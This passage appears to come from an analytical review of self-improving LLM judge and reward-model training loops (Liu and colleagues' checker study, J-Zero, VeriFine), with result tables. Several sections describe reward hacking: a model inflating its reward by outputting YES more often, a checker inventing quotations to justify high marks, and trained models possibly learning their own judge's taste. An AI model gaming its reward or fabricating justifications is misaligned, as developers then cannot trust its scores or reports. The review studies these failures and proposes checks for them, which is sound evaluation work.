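The reward rose more in the design that did not improve the judge. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the judge and checker sharing parameters. An update that makes the word YES more likely in the judge's verdicts also makes it more likely in the checker's, so the model can raise its reward by outputting YES more often. The new format removes this shortcut. The checker in the new design also considers how clear the judge's explanation is, so the format may not be the only reason for the improvement.

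The flat accuracy and the growing share of YES verdicts match the row for greater leniency. Zhou found a similar split between acceptance and correctness in a loop that trained the writing.

### A hard test score that kept rising

With the 0-to-4 format, the judge based on Qwen3.5-9B first improved on every test. After about step 130, it continued to improve on the hard criteria but got worse on everything else:

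| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria, same style as training | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria for the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Pairs of answers | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Professional tasks | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Correlation with people's ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

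Up to step 130, this is good evidence of a real gain. Physicians labeled the medical answers, people rated the summaries, and the reward used no labels. Liu and colleagues also used the judge from step 130 to choose preferred answers for training a 27B model, which then scored 81.46% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions graded with an answer key rather than by a model judge. The same model scored 80.87% without this training and 79.02% after training on the untrained judge's choices.

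The decline after step 130 is harder to interpret. The judge may have started to fit the style of its training criteria and its own checker. Late in training, the checker gave mediocre judgments a 3 or 4 and sometimes invented quotations to justify high marks. Training on such marks will make a judge more confident in its habits, whether or not they are sound.

On the other reading, the judge became stricter but its taste didn't change. If answers fail many of the hard criteria but meet most of the others, a judge that says NO more often would improve on the hard criteria and do worse on the full list. Liu and colleagues could check this by reporting accuracy separately for criteria that the answers met and criteria that they failed. They also don't report results by who wrote each answer, so the study can't show whether the judge came to favour answers like its own.

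Comparisons with other checkers don't settle the question either. When a separate 27B model did the checking, the 9B judge's correlation with people's summary ratings fell only slightly, from a peak of 0.471 to 0.459 at the end of training. This suggests that self-checking contributed to the decline. But when a frozen copy of the original 9B model did the checking, accuracy on medical answers fell from 85.0% to 76.0%, so a checker that never changes isn't a reliable safeguard.

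Liu and colleagues found that a larger outside checker produced a much worse judge of medical answers than a checker that changes with the judge (79.8% compared with 85.9% at the judges' best checkpoints), but a slightly better judge of answer pairs and a better judge of summaries. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that a larger outside checker can't replace one that changes with the judge.

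The decline doesn't always happen. A judge based on Qwen3.6-27B ended with a correlation of 0.548 on summaries, the same as at its best checkpoint and up from 0.521 before training. Its accuracy on medical answers ended at 86.5%, only 0.1 points below the best checkpoint, and its accuracy on answer pairs was still rising when training ended. But on professional tasks, it lost most of its gain.

The 27B judge was more stable than the 9B judge, but its run lasted only 75 steps, compared with 200, and included a penalty for moving far from the original model, which the 9B run didn't. A smaller Gemma 4 judge trained for 200 steps without the penalty and kept most of its gains on three of the four outside tests, so size is probably not the main cause of the difference.

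### Deciding when to stop

Liu and colleagues chose the checkpoint at step 130 with a score that combines the judge's accuracy and the checker's accuracy:

V = (A + 2 × (1 − e)) / 3

A is the share of criteria that the judge decides correctly. The checker's error, e, is the average distance between the mark it gives a judgment and the correct mark, divided by 4. The correct mark is four times the share of criteria that the judge got right in that judgment. For example, if the judge got one of two criteria right, the correct mark is 2. If the checker gives a 3, the error for that judgment is 0.25.

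Training depends on differences between the checker's marks, and these differences can be wrong by twice as much as a single mark. If two marks are each wrong by up to one point, the difference between them can be wrong by up to two.

At the start of the 9B run, the judge's accuracy was 60.8% and the checker's marks were wrong by 1.64 points on average, which gives a V of about 0.60. At step 130, accuracy was 73.7% and the error was 1.03 points, so V was about 0.74. By step 200, accuracy had risen to 75.9%, so a developer who watched only the judge's accuracy would have missed that the checker's error had grown to 1.32 points and V had fallen to about 0.70.

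The score requires human work, unlike the training reward. Liu and colleagues used 100 prompts with about 250 criteria. A model drafted the labels, and people checked each one. Both parts of the formula use these same labels, so evaluating a new checkpoint requires no further human work.

For the 9B judge, selecting a checkpoint by V worked better than selecting the one with the highest accuracy on the hard criteria. The checkpoint selected by V averaged 1.2 points below the best checkpoint for each of the four outside tests, while the one selected by accuracy averaged 5.4 points below. For the Gemma judge, both methods selected the same checkpoint.

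One of the score's three weaknesses is the small number of prompts. The 95% interval for V at step 130 was 0.685 to 0.797, which includes the value at step 200. A paired comparison of the two checkpoints might be more precise, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

Another limitation is that e measures how close the checker's marks are to the correct ones, not whether it ranks judgments correctly. Suppose half the judgments deserve a 4 and half deserve a 2, and a checker gives every judgment a 3. Its error is 0.25, slightly lower than the actual checker's error at step 130, but its marks contain no information about which judgments are better. Late in training, the actual checker tended to give everything a 3 or 4, so a developer should also measure how often it ranks two judgments of the same answer correctly.

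Finally, the developer uses the same prompts to choose among 20 checkpoints, so they have to confirm the result on a separate set of prompts. The outside tests served this purpose for Liu and colleagues.

### J-Zero: labels that don't come from the judge

The loop in *J-Zero* avoids training the judge on its own verdicts. One model, the challenger, writes difficult tasks, and another, the solver, answers them. The judge is a separate reward model that scores the answers. After each round, it trains on two kinds of pairs whose order depends on how the answers were produced:

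- The solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer the tasks.
- An answer that the challenger assembles from the solver's work on smaller subtasks counts as better than the solver's direct answer.

These labels can still be wrong. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in both orders and left out ties. In the first round, Claude agreed with 87.9% of the labels that favoured the solver over the challenger, but only 21.1% of those that favoured the assembled answer. Since the judge trained on equal numbers of each, about 55% of its labels matched Claude's verdicts, little better than chance. The assembled answers improved from the fourth round on, and Claude later agreed with 70% to 80% of the labels favouring them, while its agreement with the other labels fell to about 66%.

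The judge nevertheless improved on RM-Bench. Most of the gain came from chat questions, where accuracy rose by 3.70 points. It rose by 1.24 points on mathematics, 0.34 on code and 0.10 on safety, where the judge had started at 98.69%.

The breakdown by difficulty shows what kind of improvement this was:

| RM-Bench pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the better answer is more elaborate | 97.40% | 96.66% |
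| Normal: both answers have the same style | About 95.4% | About 95.4% |
| Hard: the worse answer is more elaborate | 85.08% | 89.85% |

With the earlier formula for separating skill from taste, the judge's estimated taste for elaborate style falls from 0.45 to 0.28, while its estimated skill rises only from 1.49 to 1.55. Accuracy on the normal pairs didn't change, so there is little sign that the judge got better at finding errors, and it mostly became less likely to let style outweigh them. By the table's standard this is a real gain, because GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the answers and the labels don't depend on the judge.

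The training pairs may have caused the change by teaching the judge to discount elaborate style without teaching it to check content. The prompt for assembling an answer from subtasks includes an instruction not to be unnecessarily verbose, and the assembled answer is then labeled as the better one for training. If the assembled answers were plainer, the judge could have learned to mark down elaborate ones. The loss on easy pairs fits this explanation but is too small to suggest a strong taste for plain answers.

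RM-Bench also can't show whether the judge came to favour the solver's style. Half of the judge's training pairs rewarded it for preferring the solver's answer to the challenger's, and about a third of those labels were wrong in later rounds, according to Claude's verdicts. A judge could learn from these pairs to recognise the solver's answers and prefer them. The researchers could check for this by running the matched-proxy test on the solver's answers.

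The solver's results are somewhat reassuring. The full loop scored higher than a loop with a frozen judge, by 1.66 points on tasks with mostly checkable answers and by 4.44 points on open-ended tasks. The gain on checkable tasks suggests that training the judge helped the solver really improve. The larger gain on open-ended tasks is weaker evidence, because the model judges that graded them may share some of the loop's taste.

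### VeriFine: the same model under two judges

In *Verifine*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked people for help whenever progress stalled. They trained a driving model that uses camera images to explain what a car should do and plan its path. A judge scored the explanations against a rubric, supplied the reward and helped choose the training examples. Between rounds, people and an AI agent discussed cases they disagreed on, and the agent revised the rubric.

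The researchers evaluated the driving models with a fixed judge, which compared each explanation with one that experts had checked, and with the loop's final judge, which scored explanations directly from the images. Both judges scored every model, including the original, so each set of results uses a single standard. Each round started from the same original model and used the same amount of training.

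| Driving model | Score from the fixed judge | Score from the loop's final judge | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.56 | 68.05 | 2.139 m |
| Trained with the fixed judge | 67.70 | 75.20 | 2.235 m |
| Round 1 | 67.30 | 77.51 | 2.177 m |
| Round 2 | 70.59 | 79.61 | 2.139 m |
| Round 3 | 71.61 | 83.13 | 2.117 m |

By round 3, the score had risen by 18.2% (11.1 points) under the fixed judge and by 22.2% (15.1 points) under the loop's own judge. The percentages understate the difference because the two judges' original scores weren't equal.

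Zhou and colleagues say the gain is larger because several actions can be safe in the same situation. The fixed judge may penalise a sensible explanation for differing from the reference, while the loop's judge can give it credit. Consistent with this account, the model trained with the fixed judge gained about 7.1 points under both judges, as one would expect if it had learned to produce explanations close to the references.

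The other possibility is that the driving model learned what its own judge scores highly. The last round gives some reason to suspect this. From round 2 to round 3, the score rose by 3.5 points under the final judge, which supplied the reward in that round, but by only 1.0 point under the fixed judge. In the previous round, the gain was larger under the fixed judge, at 3.3 points compared with 2.1.

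The driving paths' average distance from the recorded path hardly changed, so better explanations didn't bring much better planning by that measure. This result is inconclusive, though, because the reward depended on the explanations rather than on this distance, and here too a safe path counts as an error if it differs from the recorded one.

There is stronger evidence that the judge itself improved. Correlation with human scores rose from 0.55 to 0.85 for the large model that applied the rubric, and reached 0.82 for the smaller judge that supplied the reward. A separate group of annotators provided the human scores without seeing the judge's, and the researchers then froze the labels. The gain was largest on difficult scenes, such as those with pedestrians or obstacles in the car's lane, where the small judge's correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.74 between the first two rounds.

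The final judge also did well on explanations from a driving model outside the loop, so a taste for the trained model's style can't explain the result. For each of 401 new scenarios, it chose among six candidate explanations. People gave its choices an average score of 78.6, higher than the round 2 judge's average and about the same as the fixed judge's.

Neither the human labels nor the fixed judge is fully independent of the loop, however. During calibration, people could revise their scores after reading the judge's explanations, so the judge helped shape the standard that the test annotators presumably learned. The fixed judge trained on about 500,000 examples that Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini scored with the same kind of rubric, and the loop's judge learned from Claude Opus 5. If these models share a taste, part of the 18.2% gain may also reflect that taste.

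Even correct labels don't remove the gap between a loop's own results and outside ones. In the driving loop that Huang and colleagues studied, training the judge on true labels instead of its own labels reduced the first-round gap from 0.095 to 0.045.

The most useful measurement missing from VeriFine is a direct human comparison of the driving models. People could grade explanations from the original, round 2 and round 3 models for the same few hundred scenarios, without seeing a reference explanation or knowing which model wrote each one. If their grades rose by about 3.5 points in the last round, the loop's judge was probably recognising good alternatives that the fixed judge had missed, whereas a rise of about one point would probably mean the driving model had learned to match its judge's preferences.
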